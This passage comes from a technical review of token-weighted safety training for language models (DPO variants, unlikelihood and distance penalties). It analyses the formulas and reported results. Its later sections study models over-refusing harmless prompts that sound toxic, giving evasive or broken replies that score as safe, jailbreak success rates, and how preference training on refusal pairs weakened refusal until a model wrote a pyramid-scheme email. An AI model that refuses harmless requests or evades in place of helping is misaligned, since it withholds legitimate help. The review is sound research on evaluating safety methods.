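The clamp replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The constant μ is 1 for tokens of the preferred answer and −1 for tokens of the rejected answer. A rejected token therefore gets a larger weight if the harmful-leaning model assigns it a higher probability.

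The weights of rejected tokens lie between 0.22 and 1.65. A token gets 1.65 whether the harmful-leaning model assigns it twice or ten times the probability that the other model does, because both ratios exceed the limit. An ordinary word to which both models assign the same probability gets a weight of 1, as in plain DPO. The rule therefore does little to protect neutral words. It mainly raises the penalty on suspicious tokens, by up to 65%, and lowers it on safe-sounding ones.

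There are three ways to get the contrasting models. The first, which takes the least compute, is to prompt one model in two ways, once to be a harmless assistant and once to be a harmful one. The second is to fine-tune one copy on the preferred answers and another on the rejected answers. The third is to train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on the same pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The last two each require two extra training runs.

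Liu and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs about safety, and tested them on harmful requests from two benchmarks. They used another model, Llama Guard, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

| Share of safe answers | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| Weights from two instructions | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| Weights from two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 93.6% |
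| Weights from two DPO models | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Weights from instructions give almost no gain, unlike those from trained models, which give large gains. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result to a mismatch between the dataset's text and what the model itself would write. When they trained on the model's own answers, weights from instructions raised the share of safe answers from 49.8% to 68.3%, though weights from DPO models still did better, at 81.3%.

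A model that refused everything would also score 100% on this test. The LLaMA2-7B model kept its helpfulness score on ordinary instructions (8.0, compared with 7.9 for DPO), so it does not refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues do not describe any jailbreak attacks, so the figures measure responses to plain harmful requests.

To check that the choice of weights mattered, they repeated the LLaMA2-7B experiment with equal weights and with random ones. Equal weights gave 74.9% safe answers and random weights only 21%. The comparison with equal weights is more informative because the random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so about a quarter were negative if they were drawn uniformly. A negative weight reverses the training, rewarding a token of the rejected answer or penalising one of the preferred answer. The 21% result is therefore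 weak evidence of what happens when a rule merely picks the wrong tokens.

Two models' predictions can also differ for reasons unrelated to harm. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports such a failure in a method that selects tokens for safety training. When the researchers selected tokens from text written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to make safer, they got mostly line breaks, and the resulting model lost much of its safety. They attribute this to the original model's shallow alignment. The selection also depended on text length. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first token alone yielded only refusal openings such as "Sorry", while longer answers yielded words such as "illegal" and "unethical". *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and many of these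 are also punctuation and formatting.

### Rise above the reference model

DPO already needs a reference model, so comparing the model in training with its own reference costs almost nothing. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, use this comparison to find risky tokens in the rejected answer. For each token they compute

s = log p − log p₀

r = g(s)

where p is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the reference model, and g is a function that turns s into a risk score of zero or more. They suggest either ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of it. They then select the tokens whose scores stand out:

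threshold = m + κ · median |r − m|, where m is the median of r

Every token that scores at or above the threshold counts as high-risk. The method averages these tokens' scores, multiplies the average by a factor that grows during training, and adds the result to the DPO loss.

With ReLU, the threshold often excludes no tokens. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, so most of their tokens will usually have a negative s and a score of zero. If more than half of the scores are zero, the median and the typical distance from it are both zero, so the threshold is zero for any κ. Every token then passes, because no score is below zero.

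Suppose a rejected answer has ten tokens, of which one scores 0.4, another 0.1 and the rest zero. The rule selects all ten, so the average is 0.05. It was meant to select only tokens like the one at 0.4, which would make the average 0.4. The eight zeros add nothing to the gradient, so the loss acts only on the two tokens that have risen. However, it weights the small rise and the large one equally, and it divides the gradient from each by the length of the answer.

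A ReLU score is also limited because it becomes zero once a token's probability falls below its value under the reference model, and the added term then stops lowering that probability. If the reference model began its answer to a harmful request with "Certainly" 60% of the time, the term would do nothing to bring that below 60%. The added term can therefore undo a rise that happens during training, but any reduction below the starting probability must come from the DPO part of the loss.

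With softplus, the score instead becomes log(1 + p/p₀), which is half of the NPO loss with β set to 1, applied to one token instead of a whole answer. It keeps pushing a token's probability down even below the reference probability, but more weakly as the probability falls. The threshold then selects the tokens whose probabilities have fallen least, even if none has risen.

Both versions assume that a rise in a token's probability is a sign of risk. This is doubtful, because DPO is meant to make the words of preferred answers more likely, and some of those words also occur in rejected answers. For example, a harmful answer might mention that something is illegal before explaining how to do it. Training on refusals may well have made "illegal" more likely, and the rule would then penalise it.

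Despite these problems, Ji and Wan report that TLRS-DPO was safer than every method they compared it with. They worked mainly with LLaMA-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and a similar dataset from Anthropic, and again used Llama Guard as the judge. TLRS-DPO had a safety rate of 86.8%. T-REG, which derives token rewards from the model itself, scored 83.6%, TIS-DPO 82.9%, and SePO, which trains only on selected key tokens, 80.5%. Plain DPO scored 76.2%, and TLRS-DPO used only 5% more computing time. Ji and Wan report no test with jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether the model would resist them.

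In these experiments TIS-DPO beat plain DPO by 6.7 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found a gain of 22.3 points for LLaMA2-7B. The models and test conditions differ, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the benefit of token weights depends heavily on the set-up.

Ji and Wan also removed parts of their method one at a time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy was 64.8% with plain DPO, 66.5% without the token scores and 73.1% with the full method, which supports using token scores. The average risk score also fell from 0.47 to 0.31, but this is weaker evidence because the loss directly trains the model to lower it.

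### Influence on the model's predictions

Some rules look for the tokens that matter most to the model's own predictions. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, take the highest logit at the last step of an answer and measure how sensitive it is to each earlier token. Inside the model a token is a list of numbers, its embedding e, so the importance of token t is

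I(t) = Σₖ | ∂z_max / ∂eₜ,ₖ |

where k runs over the numbers in the embedding. The final weight in their method, TI-DPO, mixes this importance with a bell curve:

w(t) = λ · I(t) / Σ I + (1 − λ) · bell(t)

The curve peaks in the middle of the answer and has a standard deviation of a quarter of the answer's length. Yang and colleagues added it because models tend to neglect the middle of a long text. At the first token, the curve is at only about 14% of its peak. That seems a poor fit for refusals, because the first few tokens largely decide whether the model complies.

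In one example, a careless reply to someone with a headache suggests taking painkillers "casually" and adds that it should be fine. The method gives "painkillers" a weight of 0.91, "casually" 1.00 and "fine" 0.97, but "take" only 0.03. The formula for I(t) has no term for harm or for which answer people preferred, although these weights look sensible. Dutulescu and colleagues object that the size of this gradient shows how strongly the output depends on a token, but not whether penalising the token would hurt the preferred answer.

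TI-DPO scored an average of 62.3 across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for plain DPO. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, science, code, truthfulness and following instructions, but included no harmful requests. TI-DPO also has a second loss term that pulls the model's own answers towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. When Dutulescu and colleagues reran the method without this term on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, it scored 40.91 on their benchmarks, slightly below plain DPO's 41.02. The token weights may therefore contribute less than the original result suggests.

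Instead of using gradients, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide part of the question. They mask all its nouns and record how far the log probability of each answer token shifts. They combine this with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

score = 0.7 · shift + 0.3 · entropy

The method first rescales both quantities to between 0 and 1 within the answer, then applies the loss to a chosen fraction of the tokens, those with the highest scores. The only extra computation is a second pass through the model for each answer. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy without masking, reasoning that words such as "the" are easy to predict while informative words have many alternatives.

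Masking picks out tokens that depend on the subject of the question. For the pyramid scheme, "investors" would probably score highly, but it would also score highly in a warning about such schemes. Selecting tokens by entropy can miss parts of a harmful answer, because a model can predict the next word with high confidence. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that firmly memorised facts have low entropy, and rely on masking to catch them. They tested their method on invented authors and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Those tests measure whether a model has lost information, and a model can pass them without learning to refuse anything.

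### Conflict with the preferred answer

Dutulescu and colleagues start from the damage that a penalty might do. For each token of a rejected answer, their method GAW-PO computes g, the gradient of the token's log probability with respect to the model's parameters. This is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the token more likely. The method compares g with two other directions: g_pair, which makes the paired preferred answer more likely, and g_all, the average of such directions over the whole dataset. The comparison is a dot product, which is positive when two directions agree and negative when they conflict:

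s = max( g · g_pair, g · g_all )

w = σ( −s / max |s| )

The maximum in the second line runs over all tokens of the same rejected answer. A token gets a smaller penalty if it agrees with either direction. *Learning What to Forget* applies a similar idea to forgetting by testing whether penalising a token conflicts with the data the model should retain.

The division keeps the number inside σ between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token therefore gets only part of the penalty it would get under plain DPO. The token that conflicts most with the preferred answer can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the one that agrees most with it.

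The weights depend on context. In one rejected answer about chemistry, the word "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. Weights also tend to be higher where a mistake first appears than on the words that follow from it.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights. The researchers reduced the computation by measuring gradients in a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

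GAW-PO's reported gain over DPO was 0.97 points, but results varied widely across the 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO gained 4.36 points on a set of reasoning tasks and lost 3.50 on a set of difficult science questions. The two methods also used different learning rates, 0.00001 for GAW-PO and 0.000002 for DPO, which may account for part of the gain. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the higher rate for both, the methods behaved similarly as long as β kept the model close to the reference. GAW-PO did clearly better only when β was 0.01 or less, where plain DPO broke down.

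At the smallest β, random weights between 0 and 1 lowered the average from 47.82 to 44.46. This effect was much milder than that of Liu and colleagues' random weights, which could be negative.

None of these benchmarks tested safety. A short refusal has little in common with a long harmful answer, so g_pair may give little protection to the useful words in that answer. g_all would then have to protect them, which it could do only if the dataset also contains plenty of helpful preferred answers. In the experiments of Dutulescu and colleagues, g_pair determined the score for 79% of tokens.

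GAW-PO and TLRS-DPO can also treat the same token in opposite ways. If training on preferred answers makes "illegal" more likely in a rejected answer too, TLRS-DPO treats the rise as a risk, while GAW-PO would probably reduce the penalty because the two answers agree. An experiment on harmful requests could show which treatment is right, but neither paper compares the two methods.

| Rule | Information needed | Tests on harmful requests |
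|---|---|---|
| Labelled text: SLUNG, Wang and colleagues | A risk label for each token, here from a sentence classifier | None; tests used toxic language and invented names |
| Gap between two models: TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues | Answer pairs and two contrasting models | Yes, on LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, without jailbreaks |
| Rise above the reference: TLRS-DPO, Ji and Wan | Answer pairs and the reference model | A safety rate, mainly with LLaMA-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, without jailbreaks |
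| Influence on the last prediction: TI-DPO, Yang and colleagues | Answer pairs and gradients for each token's embedding | None |
| Dependence on the question, plus entropy: Wu and Zhou | Answers to forget, and their questions with the nouns masked | None; tests used invented authors and hazardous knowledge |
| Gradient conflict: GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues | Answer pairs and parameter gradients for both answers | None |

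## Do models refuse more after this training?

Penalising the tokens of harmful answers makes small open models give fewer harmful answers. It is less clear whether the models also refuse more, because most studies measure harm but do not count refusals. A model can become less harmful by refusing, but also by giving a harmless answer, changing the subject or writing nonsense.

### Training on safe and toxic answers together

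Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, applied the unlikelihood loss directly to harmful answers. In their method, PT-ALIGN, the model writes most of its own training data. The method takes ten areas of harm, such as fraud and privacy violation, divides each into about ten topics, and generates instructions that might draw a harmful answer. The model then answers each instruction twice, once under written rules for harmless answers and once under rules for toxic ones. This produced 16,020 triplets of an instruction, a safe answer and a toxic answer from fewer than 50 human annotations.

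The toxic answers are deliberately extreme. Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary preference pairs teach a model little about safety, because the two answers in a pair are often both safe or both harmful. The average cosine distance between the two answers, which measures how much they differ in meaning, was 0.38 for their pairs and 0.28 for ordinary preference pairs.

Training applies cross-entropy to the safe answer y⁺ and unlikelihood to the toxic answer y⁻. Apart from a common scaling factor, the loss is

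loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ⁺) − 0.4 Σₜ≥ₘ log(1 − p(yₜ⁻))

where m is the first position at which the two answers differ. The second sum skips everything before m, and this mask prevents a direct conflict. As long as the two answers are identical, the contexts are identical too, so cross-entropy would raise the probability of the same token that unlikelihood lowers. With a weight of 0.4, the two pushes cancel when 1 − p = 0.4p, which is at a probability of about 0.71. Without the mask, training would therefore hold a shared opening word near 71% instead of moving it towards 100%.

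The mask has no effect after the first token where the safe and toxic answers differ. The loss penalises every later token of the toxic answer, including "the", commas and any words that also occur in the safe answer. In a pair about suicide that Xu and colleagues print, the safe answer begins "I'm sorry" and the toxic one begins "The", so the mask removes nothing. The penalties apply only in the context of a toxic answer, which should limit the damage to ordinary text but may not prevent it.

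### What the penalty added

The main experiment used LLaMA2-13B, a base model without safety training. Xu and colleagues compared PT-ALIGN with training on the safe answers alone, with DPO on the same pairs, and with KTO, which uses unpaired answers labeled good or bad.

| LLaMA2-13B | Harm score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.21 | 74.14% | 81.36% |
| DPO | 1.12 | 77.59% | 79.66% |
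| KTO | 0.44 | 89.66% | 77.97% |
| Safe answers only | 0.43 | 98.28% | 76.27% |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.28% | 81.36% |

PT-ALIGN lowers the harm score by 1.91 points. Training on safe answers alone achieves 93% of that reduction, and the penalty adds the remaining 0.13 points. The comparison with DPO is less informative than it looks, because DPO usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, and here it started from a base model. DPO also lacks the cross-entropy term that teaches the model to write the safe answer.

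The harm score comes from a model that predicts human ratings. To produce these ratings, workers tried to bait a language model into saying something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4 (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). The paper cautions that the ratings may be poorly calibrated because workers grade differently. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) trained a small model called DeBERTa on such ratings, and Xu and colleagues followed its approach. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) found that a DeBERTa scorer gave an average of about 0.3 even when most answers were safe. If the scorer behaves similarly on the PT-ALIGN test, 0.30 is close to the lowest score a model can get. The gap between 0.43 and 0.30 could then reflect a few harmful answers, or only a difference in how the safe answers are worded.

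The harmlessness and helpfulness percentages come from the HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) test, which gives the model a request and two ready-made answers and checks which answer the model favours. MERA, a benchmark collection that includes a Russian translation of the test, lists 58 harmlessness questions, 59 helpfulness questions and 61 honesty questions. The PT-ALIGN percentages are exactly consistent with these counts and with 43 questions in a fourth category, "other".

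The model therefore answers 48 helpfulness questions correctly with the penalty and 45 without it. Even if the two models disagreed on only three questions, the same model would be right on all three by chance a quarter of the time. Harmlessness is 57 out of 58 without the penalty, so the score could improve by at most one answer, and it is the same with the penalty.

Xu and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty and removed the mask. In whole questions, their results are:

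| Training on LLaMA2-13B | Harmless, of 58 | Helpful, of 59 | All four categories, of 221 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers only | 57 | 45 | 184 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 56 | 46 | 185 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 57 | 48 | 192 |
| Penalty weight 0.7 | 56 | 46 | 185 |
| Penalty weight 1.0 | 55 | 45 | 181 |
| Weight 0.4 without the mask | 56 | 46 | 183 |

The last column is the sum of the four categories. For weights of 0.7 and 1.0, the paper's overall scores correspond to 184 and 183 rather than to the sums shown.

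Only one setting clearly beats training on safe answers alone. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence for the mask and for a weight of 0.4. Both choices are plausible, since a small weight adds little and a large one penalises more ordinary words. However, the differences are small, and picking the best weight on the same test would exaggerate its benefit. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training on Alpaca-13B with three different sets of starting examples, the number of correct answers varied by one for helpfulness and by three in the "other" category.

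In another test, the model has to choose the safer of two answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. PT-ALIGN raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy from 45.9% to 54.1%, and training on safe answers alone raised it to 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so both trained models did only slightly better than chance.

The method also lowered the harm scores of other models, but by very different amounts. Alpaca-13B's score fell from 2.28 to 0.31, while Koala-13B's fell only from 1.08 to 0.89. The score of LLaMA2-7B-chat, which already had safety training, fell by 0.17. These results do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the safe answers.

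AutoDAN, an attack that searches for readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 29.37% of attempts against LLaMA2-13B, 5.06% against the official chat version and 0.51% against the PT-ALIGN model. These percentages fit 116, 20 and 2 successes in 395 attempts. The improvement is large, but here too Xu and colleagues did not test the model trained only on safe answers, which might have resisted the attack equally well.

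### Penalising meaning instead of exact words

Lu and colleagues included no safe answers to harmful requests in their training data. They fine-tuned each base model on ordinary instructions, used the resulting model to answer toxic prompts, and kept 1,000 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as harmful. They then trained the base model again on 20,000 ordinary examples plus up to 1,000 of these harmful ones, applying cross-entropy to the ordinary examples and one of two penalties to the harmful ones.

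The first penalty is −log(1 − P(y | x)), where P is the probability of the whole harmful answer y. It resembles unlikelihood but is a sequence-level loss. As written, it would have almost no effect on a long answer, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to P. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 0.000014. The penalty did work in practice, so the researchers' code presumably adjusts for length.

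The second penalty uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move between tokens, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into another. Lu and colleagues treat tokens with similar embeddings as close together. They train the model to increase the distance between its prediction and the harmful token.

To see the difference, suppose that "Sure" is the harmful token and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 for "Certainly" and 0.1 for "Sorry". Suppose also that moving probability from "Sure" costs 0.1 per unit to "Certainly" and 1 per unit to "Sorry". The distance from the harmful token is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.13. Training could now move 0.4 of the probability from "Sure" to either alternative:

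| | Unlikelihood loss on "Sure" | Distance from "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 moves to "Certainly" | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 moves to "Sorry" | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The unlikelihood loss falls equally whether the model replaces "Sure" with a synonym or with "Sorry", because it depends only on the probability of "Sure". The second penalty favours "Sorry", because switching to a synonym hardly changes the distance from "Sure". This penalty also continues to act after "Sure" has become rare, as long as the likely alternatives are close to it in meaning.

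In practice, Lu and colleagues use a quantity that is faster to compute in general, a lower bound on the distance. Without its constant factor, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ ‖ e(yₜ⁻) − Σᵢ p(i) e(i) ‖²

where e(i) is the embedding of token i, scaled to length one. The inner sum is the average embedding of the tokens the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. The loss falls as this average moves away from the harmful token. It works only as well as the embeddings do, and tokens with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings if people use them in similar places.

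The researchers counted harmful answers to 518 toxic prompts from four test sets, after training with different numbers of harmful examples.

| Harmful answers to 518 prompts | Likelihood penalty, 1,000 examples | Distance penalty, 1,000 examples | Likelihood penalty, 100 examples | Distance penalty, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 2 | 3 | 74 | 6 |
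| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

With 1,000 examples, both penalties almost eliminate harmful answers. With 100, the likelihood penalty leaves many more than the distance penalty does, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where the difference is small. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to synonyms, because under the distance penalty a model learns about many similar words from one harmful example. This is plausible, but the distance penalty also acts separately at each token, while the likelihood penalty scores the whole answer, so some of the distance penalty's advantage may come from the token-level signal. Comparing it with the token-level unlikelihood loss would separate the two effects.

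Training on 100 safe answers instead left 75 to 88 harmful answers, depending on the model. This suggests that harmful examples can be more useful than safe ones when there are few of either. However, the researchers tuned the weight of each penalty, raising it as the number of examples fell, and apparently made no such adjustment for the safe examples.

The distance penalty also needs more data to withstand attacks. In a separate test of the method of Lu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 63.04% of the time after training with 100 harmful examples and 19.57% of the time with 1,000. The near-perfect results with 100 examples therefore apply only to plain toxic prompts.

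### Refusal without examples of refusal

Lu and colleagues also tested their models for over-refusal on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound toxic. Early in training, the models rarely refused these prompts, but they also gave more harmful answers to prompts that were actually toxic. As training made the models safer, over-refusal increased, even though the safety examples contained no refusals. Over-refusal also increased with safety in models trained on safe answers.

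The result from Lu and colleagues supports the claim that a model can learn to over-refuse without refusals in its training data. It does not support their broader conclusion that such refusals don't cause over-refusal. A likely reason for the result is that the base model can already produce refusals, having learned them from ordinary text, so when training lowers the probability of harmful answers, some of that probability shifts to refusals. The 20,000 ordinary examples may also have included a few refusals.

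The researchers then tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained toxic words, with helpful answers from another model. This made Llama 7B less safe under both penalties. When they raised the penalty weight to compensate, the model began to give answers that were not in English. Such answers could count as safe even though they were neither refusals nor useful.

Other methods carry a similar risk. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that training GPT-2 large for low toxicity required a penalty for moving away from the original model, because without it the model could produce gibberish with a low toxicity score.

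### Separating harm, refusal and broken text

In later work, *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to lower the probability of harmful text. They then gave the models harmful prompts combined with jailbreaks and counted the answers that contained refusal words. They also had a language model rate harm from 1 to 5, and they used the MMLU benchmark to measure general knowledge and perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure damage to ordinary language.

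| Before → after gradient ascent | Refusal words | Harm | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% → 79.6% | 2.67 → 2.18 | 59.1% → 50.8% | 15.2 → 26.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6% → 86.9% | 2.19 → 1.74 | 66.6% → 63.4% | 10.3 → 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.4% → 84.3% | 2.46 → 1.82 | 76.9% → 72.3% | 11.0 → 20.1 |

All three models refused more and gave less harmful answers, but their knowledge and language got worse. Much of this damage seems avoidable. When Li and colleagues restricted which parameters the training could change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used refusal words in 93.9% of answers, its harm rating fell to 1.16, and its perplexity rose only to 10.7. These figures come from gradient ascent, which is cruder than the unlikelihood loss PT-ALIGN uses, so they don't show how much damage PT-ALIGN would do.

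More refusal wording does not guarantee a matching fall in harm. On Qwen2.5-3B, another method, ELM, produced refusal words in 81.1% of answers, almost the same share as gradient ascent, but its harm rating was 1.41, compared with 2.18 for gradient ascent. ELM trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions instead of only making harmful text less likely.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) compared refusal with harm in models given ordinary fine-tuning, using 1,840 harmful prompts. One classifier judged whether each answer complied with the request, and another, Llama Guard, judged whether it was harmful. The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so many of their safe answers were not refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B, compliance and harmfulness often moved in opposite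 directions during training.

Broken text can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered many safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these answers as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers as well as their safety. Refusal wording can make a model look safer than it is. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that safety classifiers tend to treat such wording as a sign that an answer is harmless.

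Evasive text is harder to detect because it can be fluent. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes 29 safe replies with little relevance to the request. Of these, 19 were stock refusals, and the other 10 echoed the prompt without declining it or adding anything. Both groups would count as successes on a harm score.

PT-ALIGN's examples show how blurred the categories can be. Asked about running a disinformation campaign, the trained model replied that it lacked "the expertise or knowledge" to give specific instructions. This reply withholds the harmful content, but a search for "I cannot" would not find it. Xu and colleagues also print a clear refusal to complete a private address. Their results are evidence of less harm, but they give only a few examples of refusal and do not report how often the model refuses.

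| Test | Fewer harmful answers | More explicit refusals | Evasive or broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH test | No, the answers are supplied | No | No |
| Harm score or moderation label | Yes, if the classifier is reliable | No | No, and broken text can mislead it |
| Count of refusal words | No | Roughly, since wording varies | No |
| Judgement of compliance | Partly, since a compliant answer can be safe | Mostly, but evasion can look similar | Not reliably |
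| XSTest's harmless prompts | No | Only unnecessary ones | No |
| Perplexity of the model's answers | No | No | Broken text, but not fluent evasion |

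## Can pushing harmful tokens down weaken refusal?

Pushing an answer down can weaken refusal, because most losses do not control which other answers gain the lost probability. In the clearest case, DPO training meant to make a model refuse cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. However, most of the answers this training penalised were refusals, so the result is stronger evidence about badly chosen pairs than about penalties on harmful text. Penalising harmful text carries a different risk when the penalised tokens were already unlikely. Training can also make a model refuse too often.

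### How both answers can lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the preferred one, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse answers.

Preference training can weaken refusal even with one prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they would say a given statement, then used DPO to train them to prefer one reply over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over several runs. Five steps into training, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25 the main gainers were " no" and " No", which differ from "No" only in spacing and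 capitalization, so the shift toward "Yes" was temporary. On Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" were among the tokens that gained.

The push on the logits cannot explain this. When both replies are single tokens, DPO raises the logit of "No" exactly as much as it lowers that of "Never" and does not change the others, which can only make "No" more likely. But each logit is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one that is the model's hidden representation of the context and one that belongs to the token. Training also changes the hidden representation, which moves every token's logit.

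Suppose the representation were a single number, which the model multiplies by 1 to get the logit for "No", by 2 for "Never" and by −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower the number. Lowering it by 1 raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also lowers their logits by 1 and 2 respectively and raises the logit for "Yes" by 1.

In a real model, the representation moves in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, which here is the sense of negation. Tokens that match the remainder gain probability, and they may mean the opposite of the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt and one-token replies, the preferred token cannot lose probability if the representation stays fixed.

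For longer answers, they derive a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden representations across all positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The product H⁺ · H⁻ estimates how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's, while ‖H⁺‖² estimates how much raising the probability of each token in the preferred answer also raises that of the others. The score is an approximation because it replaces coefficients that vary in size and sign with 1.

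The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by score and trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, though in low-scoring groups they gained probability. Similarity in wording between the two answers in a pair did not predict the losses.

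*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that when a model is trained on many pairs at once, training on one pair changes the probability of related answers in others. It suggests this as another cause of displacement.

### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues experimented on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They took about 370 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had the model answer each one twice. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred over other answers. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. One pass of DPO over these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The same procedure cut Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell similarly on held-out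 prompts.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had refused twice in slightly different words. After DPO trained it to prefer one refusal to the other, the model wrote the email.

The penalty in such a pair falls on a refusal, so the experiment does not show that penalising harmful answers weakens refusal. Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one answer a refusal and the other compliance. The refusals then gained probability, and refusal rates did not fall. This result is reassuring because the setup is much closer to how most safety training uses a penalty. But the comparison is not quite fair, because training on the gold pairs used a learning rate five times lower. They had chosen the highest rate at which training stayed stable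 for each dataset.

Their advice is to train on pairs whose answers clearly differ. PT-ALIGN's deliberately extreme toxic answers fit that advice.

### The squeezing effect

Even when the two answers in a pair clearly differ, training on them can trigger the squeezing effect if the model was already very unlikely to give the rejected answer. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that when gradient ascent pushes one token down in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. The rest often lose some, especially if the penalised token was already unlikely.

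Suppose a model's most likely first word after a harmful request is "Sure", and "Sorry" would begin a refusal. The table shows one step of gradient ascent, which adds each logit's gradient to that logit.

| First token | Start | "Step" penalised | "Sure" penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Sorry | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| Here | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Step | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

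Penalising "Step", a harmful opening, makes the model more likely to comply. The penalty lowers the logit for "Step" by 0.99 and raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, by 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.30 for "Sorry". As a result, the probability of "Sure" rises by 0.083. "Step" had almost no probability to begin with and loses less than 0.01, so most of the increase comes from "Sorry".

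Penalising "Sure" instead makes "Sorry" the most likely token. The effect also depends on the model's starting probabilities. If "Sorry" had started at 0.600 and "Sure" at 0.300, penalising "Step" would have raised "Sorry" to 0.683. Squeezing therefore strengthens refusal at the start of an answer in a model that already tends to refuse.

The unlikelihood loss mostly avoids the problem. In the first example, it would raise "Sure" only from 0.600 to 0.601. DPO scales down its updates based on the whole answer, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that this reduction is often too weak for rejected answers the model already avoids.

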